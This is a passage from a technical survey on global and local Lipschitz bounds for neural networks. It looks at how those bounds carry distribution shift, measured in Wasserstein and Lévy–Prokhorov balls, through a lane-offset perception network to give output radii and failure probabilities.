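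Sampled ratios are only lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant L, so the norm product for the CIFAR-10 network is at most 38 times too large. Bose treats the ratios as the actual constants, which would make it exactly 38 times too large. For AlexNet, the largest ratio among a million pairs of photographs was 0.0073, but the Jacobians at only 500 images gave 1.44, about 200 times as much. Each image has its own direction of steepest response, and Zou and colleagues found that the steepness fades as the change gets larger. Two different photographs are far apart and rarely differ in the steepest direction, so the ratio between them can be far below L. Based on the Jacobians, AlexNet's norm product is at most about 1,700 times too large.

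The product of the layer constants grows quickly with depth. GoogLeNet's 21 layer constants are all below 8, yet they multiply to nearly 10 trillion. Zou and colleagues also replaced the ReLUs with identity functions. The largest ratio between pairs rose 12-fold for AlexNet and almost 23,000-fold for GoogLeNet, so ReLUs account for much of the shrinkage in the deeper network.

Recent figures for larger networks are scarce. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) calculates norm products for a collection of ResNet-18 models (18-layer residual networks). Their standard deviation is 1.22 million, so the largest must be at least about 2.4 million. The calculation uses the spectral norm of each convolutional filter reshaped into a small matrix, which can be less than the norm of the convolution itself, so these products are not proven bounds. For other networks, Kuang and colleagues cite earlier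 measurements in which the norm product was too large by factors from 100 to more than 10²⁰.

More elaborate sampling does not turn a lower estimate into a bound. CLEVER, for example, samples slopes near an image and uses extreme value theory to extrapolate to the largest slope. Luo and colleagues note that its estimates are often close but have no formal guarantee.

### Attention and layer normalisation

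Some architectures have no finite global Lipschitz constant. The main example is dot-product self-attention, the central operation of transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each one by a vector called a token. Self-attention multiplies the tokens by a weight matrix and replaces each one with a weighted average of the results. The weights in this average depend on exponentials of products between tokens, so when tokens are large, the weights can be extremely sensitive to small changes in them.

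If three tokens are the single numbers ε, t and −t, and all the weight matrices are 1, the first token's output is 0 when ε is 0 and about ε × (1 + 2t²)/3 when ε is very small. The slope at ε = 0 is 1 for t = 1, 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100. It grows without limit as t increases, so there is no finite global Lipschitz constant.

Layer normalisation, which transformers also use, subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Luo and colleagues point out that its slope grows without limit as the standard deviation approaches 0. Software usually prevents this by adding a small constant to the variance, but with a constant of 0.00001 the slope can still reach about 316.

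Pixel values are bounded, so a vision transformer with this safeguard has a finite Lipschitz constant over all possible images. But the bounds for dot-product attention that Luo and colleagues collect grow roughly with the square of the size of the tokens, and every layer multiplies the bound again.

Several designs change the architecture instead. In 2021, Kim and colleagues proposed L2 attention, in which the weights depend on the distance between tokens instead of their dot product. Its Lipschitz bound doesn't depend on the size of the tokens, but it grows with their number. Images from a given camera are split into a fixed number of patches, so the bound is constant. For 64 patches, a single attention head with 64 dimensions, and weight matrices of norm 1, the bound is about 10.2. A residual connection adds 1 to each layer's bound, so twelve such attention layers have a combined bound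 of 11.2¹², or about 4 × 10¹², excluding the other layers.

LipsFormer, a 2023 design by Qi and colleagues, rescales the vectors in the attention calculation to length 1 and removes the division by the standard deviation from layer normalisation. It also multiplies the output of each residual branch by a learned weight that starts between 0.1 and 0.2. If every branch had Lipschitz constant 1 and the weights kept their starting values, 24 blocks would have a combined bound between about 10 and 80. But the bound for its attention layer grows with the square of the number of tokens, so the branches' constants may be much larger. Luo and colleagues describe constraining the Lipschitz constant of transformers as an open problem.

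### The running example

Suppose the best available Lipschitz bound for the lane-offset network is 20 m per unit of image distance. This is similar to the bounds for small MNIST networks, though their outputs are class scores, not metres. An input radius of 0.5 then gives an output radius of 10 m. The offsets span only 3.5 m, so the bound is vacuous.

Lowering the bound by a third, as ECLipsE did for the MNIST network, would reduce the output radius to 6.7 m, which is still vacuous. The output radius of 0.1 m in the earlier sections assumed a Lipschitz constant of 0.2 m per unit, a hundredth of the original bound.

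An engineer can check whether any global bound could be good enough before spending hours on a tighter one. The Jacobian of a network with a single output is its gradient, which takes one backward pass to compute. If the gradient's length at even one image is 2 m per unit, then L is at least 2, and no global Lipschitz bound can give an output radius below 1 m.

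## Local Lipschitz bounds and when they apply to a Wasserstein ball

The lane-offset network may be very steep at some image that no camera would produce, and every global Lipschitz bound must account for that image. The network may be much flatter near real road images, so a local bound covering only images within a certain distance of a test image can be far smaller. But a Wasserstein ball of finite order includes distributions with a few images outside any such region, so the local bound does not automatically apply to the whole ball.

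### How local methods work

A ReLU network is linear wherever none of its units switches between active and inactive, so most local methods start by finding the units that cannot switch. For all images within a distance R of a test image, the input to a first-layer unit differs from its value at the test image by at most R times the length of the unit's weight vector. If that length is 2 and R is 1, a unit whose input is 3 at the test image has an input between 1 and 5 for all these images, so it is always active and passes its input on unchanged. A unit whose input is −3 at the test image is always inactive, and we can delete it. If R is 2, the ranges become −1 to 7 and −7 to 1, and both units may switch.

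The ranges of the first layer's outputs give ranges for the second layer's inputs, and so on through the network. With plain interval arithmetic, every unit can take its worst value at once, so the ranges widen quickly with depth. Linear bounds usually widen more slowly because they confine each unit between two linear functions of the network's input, which preserves some of the dependence between units.

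The next step is to bound the Jacobian over the region. In *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues compute a lower and an upper limit for each entry over a box-shaped region, replace each entry by its largest possible absolute value, and take the norm of the matrix. This norm is a valid local Lipschitz bound because the straight line between any two images in the box stays inside the box, and the output changes along that line by at most the largest Jacobian norm times the line's length.

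The bound depends on the region. Take the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), for which LipSDP gives 2 although L is 1. Between 4 and 6, one unit is always active and the other always inactive, so the bound is exactly 1. Between −1 and 11, both units may switch, so each can contribute a slope anywhere from 0 to 1, and the bound is 2 again.

Small uncertainties in the partial derivatives add up when the input has many pixels. If the tightest range the method can give for each of the 4,096 partial derivatives is −0.01 to 0.01, its Lipschitz bound is 0.01 × √4,096 = 0.64 m per unit, even if the true gradient is close to zero.

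In *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, Avant and Morgansen (2021) fix one of the two inputs at the test image, so their constant is an anchored slope restricted to the region. This gives a tighter bound for ReLUs that may switch on or off within the region. For example, if a unit's input is −1 at the test image and can rise to at most 1, its output rises by at most 1 while its input rises by 2. The unit therefore passes on at most half of any change from the test image. This factor approaches 1 as the region grows.

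Avant and Morgansen multiply each row of a layer's weight matrix by its unit's factor, remove the columns that belong to inactive units in the previous layer, and take the spectral norm. The product of these norms bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. This bound is loose when successive layers stretch different directions, but the method is fast enough for AlexNet and for VGG-16, a larger image classifier. They also correct a common oversight about max pooling. When pooling windows overlap, one large value can appear in several outputs, so the Lipschitz constant of max pooling exceeds 1. For example, it is 2 for windows three pixels wide that move two pixels at a time.

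### Exact search

Jordan and Dimakis showed in 2020 how to find the exact local Lipschitz constant of almost any ReLU network. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks* that the method looks for the largest Jacobian norm among the activation patterns that occur in the region. A pattern lists which units are active, so a network with 300 units could have up to 2^300 patterns, or about 10^90.

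Jordan and Dimakis write the search as a mixed-integer program, in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. A unit that cannot switch within the region needs no such variable, so smaller regions are easier to search. Avant and Morgansen still consider the method suitable only for very small networks. It works only for the 1-norm and the maximum norm. For a network with one output, a Lipschitz constant in the maximum norm is also a valid Euclidean bound, but for an input of 4,096 pixels it can be 64 times too large.

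Branch-and-bound methods, such as LipBaB (2021), divide the problem into parts, bound each part separately, and keep dividing the part with the largest bound. For example, splitting the interval from −1 to 11 at zero fixes whether each unit of ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is active on each side, so the bound falls from 2 to the exact value of 1. The largest bound among the remaining parts is valid at every stage, so the search can stop early. In the worst case, the number of parts grows exponentially with the number of units that may switch.

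### ECLipsE-Gen-Local

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* uses the region to narrow the slope limits of each unit. If a tanh unit's input stays between 2 and 3, for example, its slope is between 0.010 and 0.071. The method finds such limits as it moves through the network:

1. Compute a Lipschitz bound from the network's input to each unit in the next layer.
2. Multiply it by the radius of the region. The result limits how far the unit's input can differ from its value at the centre.
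3. Find the smallest and largest slope of the activation function over that range.
4. Use these slopes to choose the layer's multipliers, and pass the updated matrix on to the next layer.

The paper proves that narrower slope limits never worsen the best bound from the full semidefinite program. The most accurate variant chooses a separate multiplier for each unit, a faster variant uses one multiplier per layer, and the fastest replaces the optimisation with a formula that takes almost no time to compute.

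One experiment used a random-weight network with five inputs, 30 layers and 128 units per layer. Its norm product was 3.07 × 10¹⁰, and its Jacobian norm at the centre of the region was 0.0015. As the radius of the region was reduced from 5 to 1/3,125, the bounds fell by many orders of magnitude, with a sharp drop at 1/25 for the most accurate variant and at 1/125 for the faster one. At the smallest radii, both bounds were nearly tight, because they were close to the Jacobian norm, which is a lower limit on the local constant.

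The gain was much smaller on a trained network, an MNIST classifier with three hidden layers of 128 units that was trained to have small derivatives. For each image, a Lipschitz bound guarantees a distance within which no change can alter the predicted digit. Local bounds on regions with radii from 1/256 to 1/2 made this guaranteed distance 6.14 times larger on average than the norm product, which was 236. Some of that improvement comes from the semidefinite method rather than the smaller region.

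The advantage also shrinks as the region grows. The paper recommends a global method for large regions, where the local bound is close to the global one. Kuang and colleagues similarly write that propagating ranges from layer to layer becomes uninformative on large regions. They also note that the local constant can be approximated to any accuracy in polynomial time if the region is sufficiently small.

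### Why a local bound can fail

Let f be 0 between −1 and 1 and rise with slope 2 on either side, so its local Lipschitz constant between −1 and 1 is 0. Let the ball have W_1 radius 0.5 and a centre with all its mass at 0. The output distribution can change even though 0.5 is well inside the flat region, because the ball also contains the distribution that moves 1% of the mass to 50. Since f(50) = 98, the W_1 distance between the output distributions is then 0.98, almost the maximum of 1 that the global constant allows.

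Using a smaller input radius or a higher finite order does not help. With a radius of 0.005, we can move 0.01% of the mass to 50, which gives an output distance of 0.0098. The same move is possible in a W_2 ball of radius 0.5, and the W_2 distance between the outputs is again 0.98. When the centre is a single point, the smallest factor that works for small balls of any finite order is the anchored slope, which takes distant inputs into account.

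The exponential function is a more extreme case. Ernst and colleagues used it to show that a fixed propagation factor need not exist, but they also found one that holds for a restricted set of shifts. If the input has a standard normal distribution that can change only by a shift of at most M, they calculate a W_2 factor of e × (e^M − 1)/M, which is 4.7 for M = 1 and 17.3 for M = 3.

A Wasserstein ball contains distributions other than shifted bell curves. Shifting the curve by 0.5 raises the mean output by 1.07. Moving 1/400 of the mass from near 0 to near 10 gives the same W_2 distance but raises the mean output by about 55. Moving smaller shares of the mass further can raise the mean output without limit at that same distance, so no finite factor bounds the increase across the whole ball.

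Le and colleagues found a similar difference between Wasserstein orders in real image classifiers. They constructed distributions within a Wasserstein distance of 0.5 of the CIFAR-10 test images, using the Euclidean metric and perturbing the images that were easiest to misclassify first. One classifier, trained to resist such attacks, was 95.2% accurate on the original images. The strongest attacks lowered its accuracy to 83.7% in the W_∞ ball, 68.1% in the W_2 ball and 57.4% in the W_1 ball. The true worst-case accuracy may be lower, because the attacks may not find the worst distribution.

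### When the global constant is exact

The global constant can also give too loose a bound. Le and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to |x| for x between −1 and 1 and to |x|/2 + 1/2 elsewhere. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, but if the centre puts all its mass on 2, the mean loss over a W_1 ball of radius r rises by at most r/2. The slope of 1 occurs only between −1 and 1, where the loss is lower than at the centre, so moving mass there does not raise the mean.

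The output radius also depends on reductions in the loss. Moving from 2 to 0 lowers the loss from 1.5 to 0, so the anchored slope is 1.5/2 = 0.75. The global constant therefore overstates the output radius by only a third, compared with a factor of 2 for the effect on the mean loss.

Le and colleagues also give a condition under which the global constant is exact for the mean loss of a ReLU classifier over a W_1 ball. The steepest linear region must extend to infinity in its steepest direction, and moving in that direction must raise a wrong class's score relative to the right one as fast as the Jacobian norm allows. The proof moves a tiny share of the mass very far in this direction. The mass may cross a long flat stretch before it reaches the steep region, but the effect of that stretch on the average slope vanishes as the distance grows. For example, moving a distance d of at least 0.5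 from a centre at 0 changes max(0, 2x − 1) by 2d − 1, so the change per unit of distance approaches 2 as d grows.

Their similar lower bound for smooth networks, which does not require a region that extends to infinity, cannot hold in general. If the last hidden layer uses tanh, the class scores are bounded, and so is the loss. The mean loss therefore cannot keep rising in proportion to the radius.

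Pixel values are bounded, so an image in the running example can move a distance of at most 64. The steepest part of the network may also lie far from every road image. A factor smaller than the global constant may therefore suffice, provided that it covers moves of every length up to 64.

### W_∞ balls and bounded inputs

In a W_∞ ball of radius 0.5, no image moves more than 0.5, so a Lipschitz bound that holds within that distance of each centre image is enough. The bound can differ between images. If it is 0.1 m per unit for half of them and 0.3 for the other half, the W_∞ output radius is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 m. The W_1 output radius depends on the average bound and is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 m.

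A radius of 0.5 is within the range that *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* tested on MNIST, although the lane-offset network has more inputs. The method has to run once for each test image, so 10,000 images would take less than three hours at one second each but about five weeks at five minutes each. The main drawback is still that using a W_∞ ball requires a strong assumption about deployment.

We could instead bound the network's Lipschitz constant over every possible image. The bound would be valid for Wasserstein balls of any order, because the region contains every image. But the smallest Euclidean ball containing them all is centred on uniform mid-grey and has a radius of 32, far larger than the regions on which local methods work well.

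A local Lipschitz constant can grow very quickly with the size of the region. Ernst and colleagues bound the solution of a diffusion equation whose coefficient and source term are random. If the logarithm of the coefficient and the source both have size at most r, their Lipschitz bound is proportional to (1 + r) × e^(3r). Increasing r from 1 to 2 makes the bound about 30 times larger.

### Using the output range

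A limited output range leads to a more useful repair. Suppose that for every image x in the support of the centre and every image y within a distance R of x, the output changes by at most L_R × ‖x − y‖. Let D be the width of the output range, so that no two outputs differ by more than D. Then one factor covers every move that starts at a centre image:

factor = max(L_R, D/R).

If a centre image moves by at most R, the local bound applies. If it moves farther, the output changes by at most D, which is less than D/R times the distance moved. Every pair in a transport plan from the centre to another distribution starts at a centre image, so the proof of the propagation inequality still works with L replaced by the larger of the local Lipschitz constant and D/R. The inequality then holds for every order p and for the whole ball.

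In the running example, D is 3.5 m. With L_R = 0.3 and R = 10, the factor is max(0.3, 3.5/10) = 0.35. An input radius of 0.5 then gives an output radius of 0.175 m, while the global bound of 20 gave a vacuous radius of 10 m.

A larger R reduces D/R but usually increases L_R, and the best R makes them equal. The table shows how large R has to be, assuming L_R is no larger than D/R.

| Radius R of the local bound | Uniform brightening of the same size | D/R | Output radius for an input radius of 0.5 |
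|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 grey levels | 7 | 3.5 m (vacuous) |
| 2 | 8 grey levels | 1.75 | 0.875 m |
| 10 | 40 grey levels | 0.35 | 0.175 m |
| 17.5 | 70 grey levels | 0.2 | 0.1 m |
| 64 | 255 grey levels | 0.055 | 0.027 m |

An output radius of 0.1 m therefore requires a bound of 0.2 m per unit on regions 35 times as wide as the input radius. The MNIST regions in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* had radii of at most 0.5. The formula makes it valid to use local bounds, but proving a small L_R over such large regions is still difficult.

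### Higher orders

Assuming a higher order for the input than we need for the output makes long moves rarer. In a W_2 ball of radius r, at most a share (r/R)² of the mass moves further than R. That mass changes the output by at most D, and the rest obeys the local bound, so the W_1 output radius is at most

L_R × r + D × (r/R)².

With L_R = 0.3, R = 5 and r = 0.5, this is 0.15 + 0.035 = 0.185 m. The previous formula needs R of about 9.5 for the same radius. For a W_4 ball, the power is 4, and R = 2 is enough for a radius of 0.164 m.

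Ernst and colleagues prove a more general result that does not require a limited output range. They choose a reference point and let the local Lipschitz constant grow with distance from it. If the average of the constant's 2p-th power is at most C under both distributions, then

W_p(f#P, f#Q) ≤ 2 × C^(1/(2p)) × W_2p(P, Q).

The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to separate the local constant from the distance moved, which doubles the order on the input side. Ernst and colleagues note that Hölder's inequality can reduce the order towards p if higher powers of the local constant also have finite averages.

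Suppose all the centre images lie within 20 of a reference image, and the Lipschitz bound is 0.3 within 30 of the reference and 20 over all images. An image has to move at least 10 to leave the region where the 0.3 bound holds, so in a W_2 ball of radius 0.5 at most 1 in 400 images can leave it. The average squared constant in deployment is then at most 0.3² + 20²/400 = 1.09, and the theorem gives a W_1 output radius of 2 × √1.09 × 0.5 = 1.04 m.

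This is much better than 10 m. But in the same example the local bound of 0.3 holds within 10 of every centre image, so the formula that uses the output range gives 0.175 m. The theorem of Ernst and colleagues is more useful for modules whose outputs have no natural limit. Its condition on the deployment distribution needs a separate argument, like the one about images leaving the flatter region, because the average depends on how much probability mass is far away.

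### Failure probabilities need a smaller region

A bound on the failure probability can use a much smaller region than a bound on the output radius. Suppose every tested error is at least δ away from the unsafe set, and let R = δ/L_R. An image that moves less than R changes the error by less than L_R × R = δ, which is not enough to cause a failure. Every failure therefore comes from an image that moved at least R, and

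failure probability ≤ (r/R)^p = (L_R × r/δ)^p.

This is the earlier bound (ρ/δ)^p with ρ = L_R × r. The network's steepness beyond R no longer matters, because the calculation already counts every image that moves that far as a failure.

With δ = 0.7 m and L_R = 0.3, R is 2.3, equivalent to brightening every pixel by 9 grey levels. For an input radius of 0.5, the failure probability is at most 21% in a W_1 ball and at most 4.6% in a W_2 ball. If the true offsets may also change, the same argument applies to a ball over image–offset pairs with the weighting described earlier.

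The bounds are still too weak for a target of 1 failure in 10,000. But without the local bound, the global constant of 20 would give no information, because it allows an image to fail after moving only 0.035.

### Lévy–Prokhorov balls

*Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* uses ambiguity sets called Lévy–Prokhorov balls, in which a share s of the mass can move anywhere and the rest can move by at most a distance ε.

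Propagating such a ball requires a Lipschitz bound only within ε of each centre image. With ε = 0.5, a local bound of 0.3 and s = 1/10,000, all but 1 in 10,000 outputs move by at most 0.15 m. The others move by at most 3.5 m, so the W_1 output radius is at most 0.15 + 3.5/10,000 = 0.15035 m.

For any distance R, a Wasserstein ball of radius r and finite order p lies inside the set of distributions that can be reached from its center by moving at most a share s = (r/R)^p of the probability mass farther than R. This share is large, at 25% for W_1 and 6% for W_2 when r = 0.5 and R = 2. A direct argument that at most 1 camera frame in 10,000 is badly corrupted is therefore much more useful than a share derived from a Wasserstein radius. That argument might rest on the camera's maintenance records or on a fault detector with a known miss rate.

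### Images outside the test set

So far, the local bound had to hold around every image in the support of the centre. If the centre is the test set, an engineer can check the bound around each image. But measuring the sampling error at the output, as an earlier section recommended, makes the true test distribution P the centre. The support of P includes images that nobody has collected, which a bound around the collected images does not cover.

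Statistical sampling can fill this gap. If an engineer fixes L_R = 0.3 and R = 10 in advance and proves the bound around each of 10,000 independent test images, then with 99% confidence the bound holds around at least 99.95% of images drawn from P. On the remaining 0.05%, the output can change by at most 3.5 m, which adds less than 0.002 m to the W_1 output radius. The total radius is 0.177 m for the shift plus 0.057 m for the sampling error in the outputs. For W_2, the uncertified images raise the radius for the shift from 0.175 m to 0.192 m.

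Mangal and colleagues also use probability, but their property is different. They call a network probabilistically Lipschitz if

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ k × ‖x − x′‖

holds with probability at least 1 − ε for two inputs x and x′ drawn independently from the same distribution, given that they are within a distance r of each other. The distribution comes from a generative model, a network that turns random numbers into images.

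The PROLIP algorithm takes a box of these random numbers and computes a box that contains all the resulting images. It then bounds the Jacobian of the perception network over the image box. It outputs a Lipschitz bound, the largest distance between two images in the box, and the probability that two independent draws both fall in the box. The result is proved rather than estimated, but it applies to the generative model and only approximately to real images.

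Covering a whole distribution this way is difficult. A box that contains 1% of the draws contains only 0.01% of the pairs, so a hundred such non-overlapping boxes cover 1% of all pairs. Mangal and colleagues sketch a search that adds up these probabilities until they reach 1 − ε, but they acknowledge that the sum may fall short even when the property holds. With non-overlapping boxes, the sum can reach 1 − ε only if a single box contains at least 1 − ε of the distribution.

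A probabilistic Lipschitz bound is not enough for a Wasserstein ball, even if it holds with probability 1, because it only compares inputs drawn from the distribution at the ball's centre. For example, let P be uniform between 0 and 1, and let f be 0 up to 1 and then rise with slope 100. Any two inputs drawn from P have the same output, so f is probabilistically Lipschitz with k = 0. Shifting P by 0.1 moves a tenth of the inputs above 1 and raises the mean output from 0 to 0.5. This failure does not depend on a few inputs moving far, since the W_∞ distance between the two input distributions is only 0.1.

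The property would have to cover pairs in which only x comes from P and x′ can be any image within R of x. We could adapt PROLIP by enlarging each image box by R in every direction before bounding the Jacobian. Each box would then contribute its probability instead of the square of its probability, so a hundred separate boxes with probability 1% each could cover the whole distribution. But the Jacobian would be harder to bound over the enlarged boxes. A box that extends by 10 in each of 4,096 pixels contains every possible image, so the method would need regions shaped like Euclidean balls to improve on a global bound.

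## Propagating region by region and layer by layer

In the bounds so far, the centre image where the network is steepest sets the propagation factor, even if it is one image in ten thousand. *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance* proves a bound in which such an image can count only in proportion to its share of the probability mass. The method also handles continuous centre distributions, which we cannot push through a network point by point.

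### Replacing the centre with weighted points

The method divides the input space into regions, picks a point c_k in each, and moves all the region's mass to that point. The weight of c_k is therefore the probability of its region under the centre P. Pushing the weighted points through f is exact and takes one evaluation of f per point.

Moving the mass introduces a discretisation error θ, which is the p-th root of the average p-th power of the distance moved. For example, if P is uniform between 0 and 1 and the points 0.25 and 0.75 each represent half the interval, θ is 0.125 for p = 1. If each region contains the inputs closest to its point, θ equals the W_p distance between P and the weighted points. *discretize_distributions* (2025) presents a Python tool that replaces mixtures of Gaussians with weighted points and computes a certified bound on this error.

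A finite test set already consists of weighted points, so θ is zero if each image is its own point. Grouping similar images would reduce the number of points, but θ would then be the typical distance from an image to the point that represents it. For photographs, that distance is probably much larger than the input radius of 0.5.

Each point also needs two numbers, α_k and β_k, neither of them negative, such that

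‖f(x) − f(c_k)‖^p ≤ α_k × ‖x − c_k‖^p + β_k

for every input x. If β_k is zero, the smallest possible α_k is the p-th power of the anchored slope at c_k. If α_k is zero, the smallest possible β_k is the p-th power of the largest distance between f(c_k) and any other output. Many pairs between these extremes are also valid.

Let α_max be the largest α_k. The main theorem states that every distribution in the ball of radius r around P has its pushforward within

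ρ = (α_max × (r + θ)^p + weighted average of β_k)^(1/p)

of the pushed points. If every β_k is zero and every α_k is L^p, this is L × (r + θ), the ordinary Lipschitz bound with the discretisation error added to the radius. For linear functions the theorem gives nothing better, because a linear function is equally steep around every point.

### The proof

By the triangle inequality, any distribution Q within r of P is within r + θ of the weighted points. Under an optimal plan for moving the weighted points onto Q, the average p-th power of the distance moved is therefore at most (r + θ)^p. Pushing this plan through f gives a plan between the outputs, so we need to find how large the average p-th power of the output distance can be when the input plan satisfies this bound.

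The paper answers this with Lagrangian duality, which replaces the budget with a price λ for each unit of distance to the p-th power. For any λ ≥ 0, the p-th power of the output distance is at most

λ × (r + θ)^p + weighted average of the largest net gain at c_k,

where the net gain from moving c_k to x is ‖f(x) − f(c_k)‖^p − λ × ‖x − c_k‖^p. If λ = α_max, the net gain at c_k is never more than β_k, which proves the theorem.

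A smaller λ can give a smaller bound when the input space is bounded, as it is for images. The net gain then stays finite even if λ is below α_max, because points can't move arbitrarily far. The paper notes this possibility but uses λ = α_max, which is always valid.

### Known and uncertain distributions

The inequality for α_k and β_k has to hold over the whole input space, because some distribution in the ball may move mass from c_k to any input. If P is known exactly and r is zero, the only mass to account for is what the method itself moved to c_k, all of it from c_k's own region. The paper's second theorem therefore requires the inequality only within each region. It also replaces α_max × (r + θ)^p with a sum in which each α_k multiplies only the distance moved within its own region, so a steep region's effect on the bound depends on how much mass it contains.

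The two theorems can give very different results. Take the function from the previous section that is 0 between −1 and 1 and rises with slope 2 on either side. Let P be uniform between −1 and 1, and use a single point at 0. All the outputs are 0, and applying the second theorem to the interval from −1 to 1 gives an error of 0. The first theorem also includes the slope outside the interval, so α_max is 4 for p = 2. Since θ is 0.58, the bound is 1.15 even when r is almost zero.

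The paper gives a similar example with a matrix that multiplies one coordinate by 2 and the other by 0.1. If discretisation moves all the mass along the second coordinate, the output moves by only 0.1 × θ. The first theorem uses only the size of the move, so its bound must cover the worst direction, which gives 2 × θ.

As with the sampling error, we can avoid this loss by applying the triangle inequality at the output. The second theorem bounds the discretisation error, and the Lipschitz constant bounds the effect of the shift alone. In the example with the flat interval, r = 0.1 then gives an output radius of 0 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, compared with 1.35 from the first theorem. If the centre is a finite test set, θ is zero and this loss does not occur.

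### The sigmoid at 5

The paper's example uses the sigmoid function with p = 2 and a point at 5, where the output is 0.993. Since p is 2, each α is the square of a slope. The table compares three valid pairs for the case where this point carries all the mass.

| Slope (square root of α) | β | Output radius for r = 1 | Output radius for r = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (global constant) | 0 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
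| 0.13 (anchored slope) | 0 | 0.13 | 1.04 |
| 0.09 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

The sigmoid's outputs lie between 0 and 1, so for r = 8 the first two pairs give vacuous bounds and the third gives a nearly vacuous one. For r = 1 the third pair gives by far the worst bound, because the constant β applies in full even if no mass moves.

The third pair is useful if the point has little mass. Suppose the point has 1% of the mass, and every other point has a slope of at most 0.09 with β = 0. For r = 1, with the anchored slope at 5, the largest slope is 0.13, so the output radius is also 0.13. The third pair lowers the largest slope to 0.09 and adds only 0.01 × 0.4 under the square root, which gives an output radius of 0.11.

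A footnote in the paper sets α to the Lipschitz constant L, but the theorem requires L^p. In the paper's algorithm, the first line that computes a bound also omits the matching root. For the anchored slope with r = 1, that line would give 0.0169 instead of 0.13. The algorithm would then return this invalid bound because it would find no lower candidate.

### Exchanging slopes for constants

Finding the best pair for every point is generally intractable, so the algorithm tries only the two extremes, a slope with no constant and a constant with no slope. The steps below restore the missing root.

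1. For each point, compute α_k for the case β_k = 0, and β_k for the case α_k = 0.
2. Start with the bound that uses slopes for every point, which is the largest slope times r + θ.
3. Sort the points from steepest to flattest.
4. Replace the steepest remaining slope with its constant and recompute the bound.
5. Keep the change if the bound falls, and go back to step 4. Otherwise undo the change and stop.

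Suppose the test set for the lane-offset network has 1,000 images. The best available slope is 20 m per unit for one image, 10 for another and 0.35 for the rest. For a W_1 input radius of 0.5, the starting bound is 0.5 × 20 = 10 m. The outputs span 3.5 m, so each slope replaced with a constant adds 3.5/1,000 = 0.0035 m to the bound. Replacing the steepest slope lowers the bound to 5 + 0.0035 = 5.0035 m, and replacing the next one lowers it to 0.175 + 0.007 = 0.182 m. A third replacement would raise it to 0.1855 m, so the algorithm stops after two. The previous section made the same kind of allowance for images without a certified local bound.

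The stopping rule can end the search too early. If both steep images had a slope of 20, replacing one would leave the largest slope unchanged and add 0.0035 m, so the algorithm would stop at 10 m. Trying every possible number of replacements avoids this. In this example, that takes at most 1,000 evaluations of a short formula, which is much faster than computing the slopes.

For failure probabilities, it is better to treat the steep images as escaped mass than to convert them into distance. *Learn-To-Propagate* uses ambiguity sets in which a share q of the mass has escaped and can have any distribution, while the rest lies in a Wasserstein ball. With the two steep images as the escaped mass, q is 0.2%. Suppose the outputs are absolute errors, all tested errors lie at least 0.7 m from the unsafe set, and the input radius of 0.5 is a W_2 radius. Using the two images' Lipschitz constants gives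 an output radius of 0.235 m and a failure bound of 11.3%. Treating the images as escaped mass gives a bound of 6.25% + 0.2%, or about 6.5%.

### Computing the slopes

To find the slopes and constants, the paper divides the input space into pieces and computes linear lower and upper bounds on f(x) − f(c_k) in each piece. This works in a few dimensions, but with 4,096 pixels, cutting every axis in half once produces 2^4096 pieces. For images, the practical option is the previous section's method of combining a local Lipschitz bound with the limited output range.

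The paper also combines these limits incorrectly for functions with several outputs. It uses the larger of the norms of the lower and upper limits, which can be too small. Suppose the first output changes by between −1 and 0 and the second by between 0 and 1. The lower limit (−1, 0) and the upper limit (0, 1) both have length 1, but the possible change (−1, 1) has length 1.41. Taking the largest absolute change in each output before computing the norm gives a valid bound. The problem does not affect the lane-offset network, which has only one output.

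### Tests in up to ten dimensions

The first experiment compares two ways of placing the points when P is a known Gaussian. One spaces them evenly, and the other puts more points where P has more mass and along the directions in which it varies most. The functions multiply each coordinate by a number and clip the result. The table shows the second theorem's bounds on the W_2 error.

| Dimension | 10 points, optimised | 10 points, even | 1,000 points, optimised | 1,000 points, even |
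|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.273 | 0.336 | 0.009 | 0.017 |
| 2 | 0.194 | 0.383 | 0.025 | 0.054 |
| 3 | 0.198 | 0.543 | 0.041 | 0.180 |
| 4 | 0.804 | 1.847 | 0.211 | 0.616 |

Optimised placement makes the bound about two to four times smaller with 1,000 points. The rows are less useful for judging the effect of dimension, because *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance* uses a different function and distribution in each one. In three dimensions, the function multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and clips the result at 2, but that coordinate is always close to 3, so the first output is always 2. The function multiplies the second coordinate by 0.001, so only the third output varies noticeably, with a standard deviation of about 0.035. A single point at the mean would have a true error of about 0.035, which is less than the bound of 0.041 for 1,000 points.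 In four dimensions, the fourth output varies much more, so the extra points help.

For the sigmoid and a Gaussian centred near 0, the bound falls from 0.05 with five points to 0.03 with ten. When the distribution is known, adding points brings the bound towards zero in all the paper's examples. With an input radius of 0.1, the bound levels off at a positive value because extra points reduce the discretisation error but not the shift.

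The steepness of the function can affect the bounds more than the number of dimensions does. The bounds for the Dubins car, a simple vehicle model with three state variables, are consistently larger than those for a system of four connected water tanks. One step of the car model can double the distance between two states, because a small difference in heading becomes a difference in position. The tank model shrinks distances to about three quarters of their original size.

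Another experiment increases the input radius up to about 5. For the functions with bounded outputs, the output radius eventually stops growing, while the Lipschitz bound keeps rising in proportion to the input radius. The gap becomes very large, but much of it has little practical value. The output radius levels off once the algorithm has replaced the slopes with constants, and by then the output ball contains every distribution the function can produce, so the bound is vacuous. The comparison is useful at smaller radii, where the new bounds are also lower than the Lipschitz bounds for the nonlinear functions, and often lower than the input radius itself.

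### Scaling with dimension

The paper proves that the discretisation error can be as small as we like, but its general guarantee uses a uniform grid. To keep the error at the output below ε, the number of grid points has to be at least

(2^(1/p) × L × d^(1/p) × side length / ε)^d,

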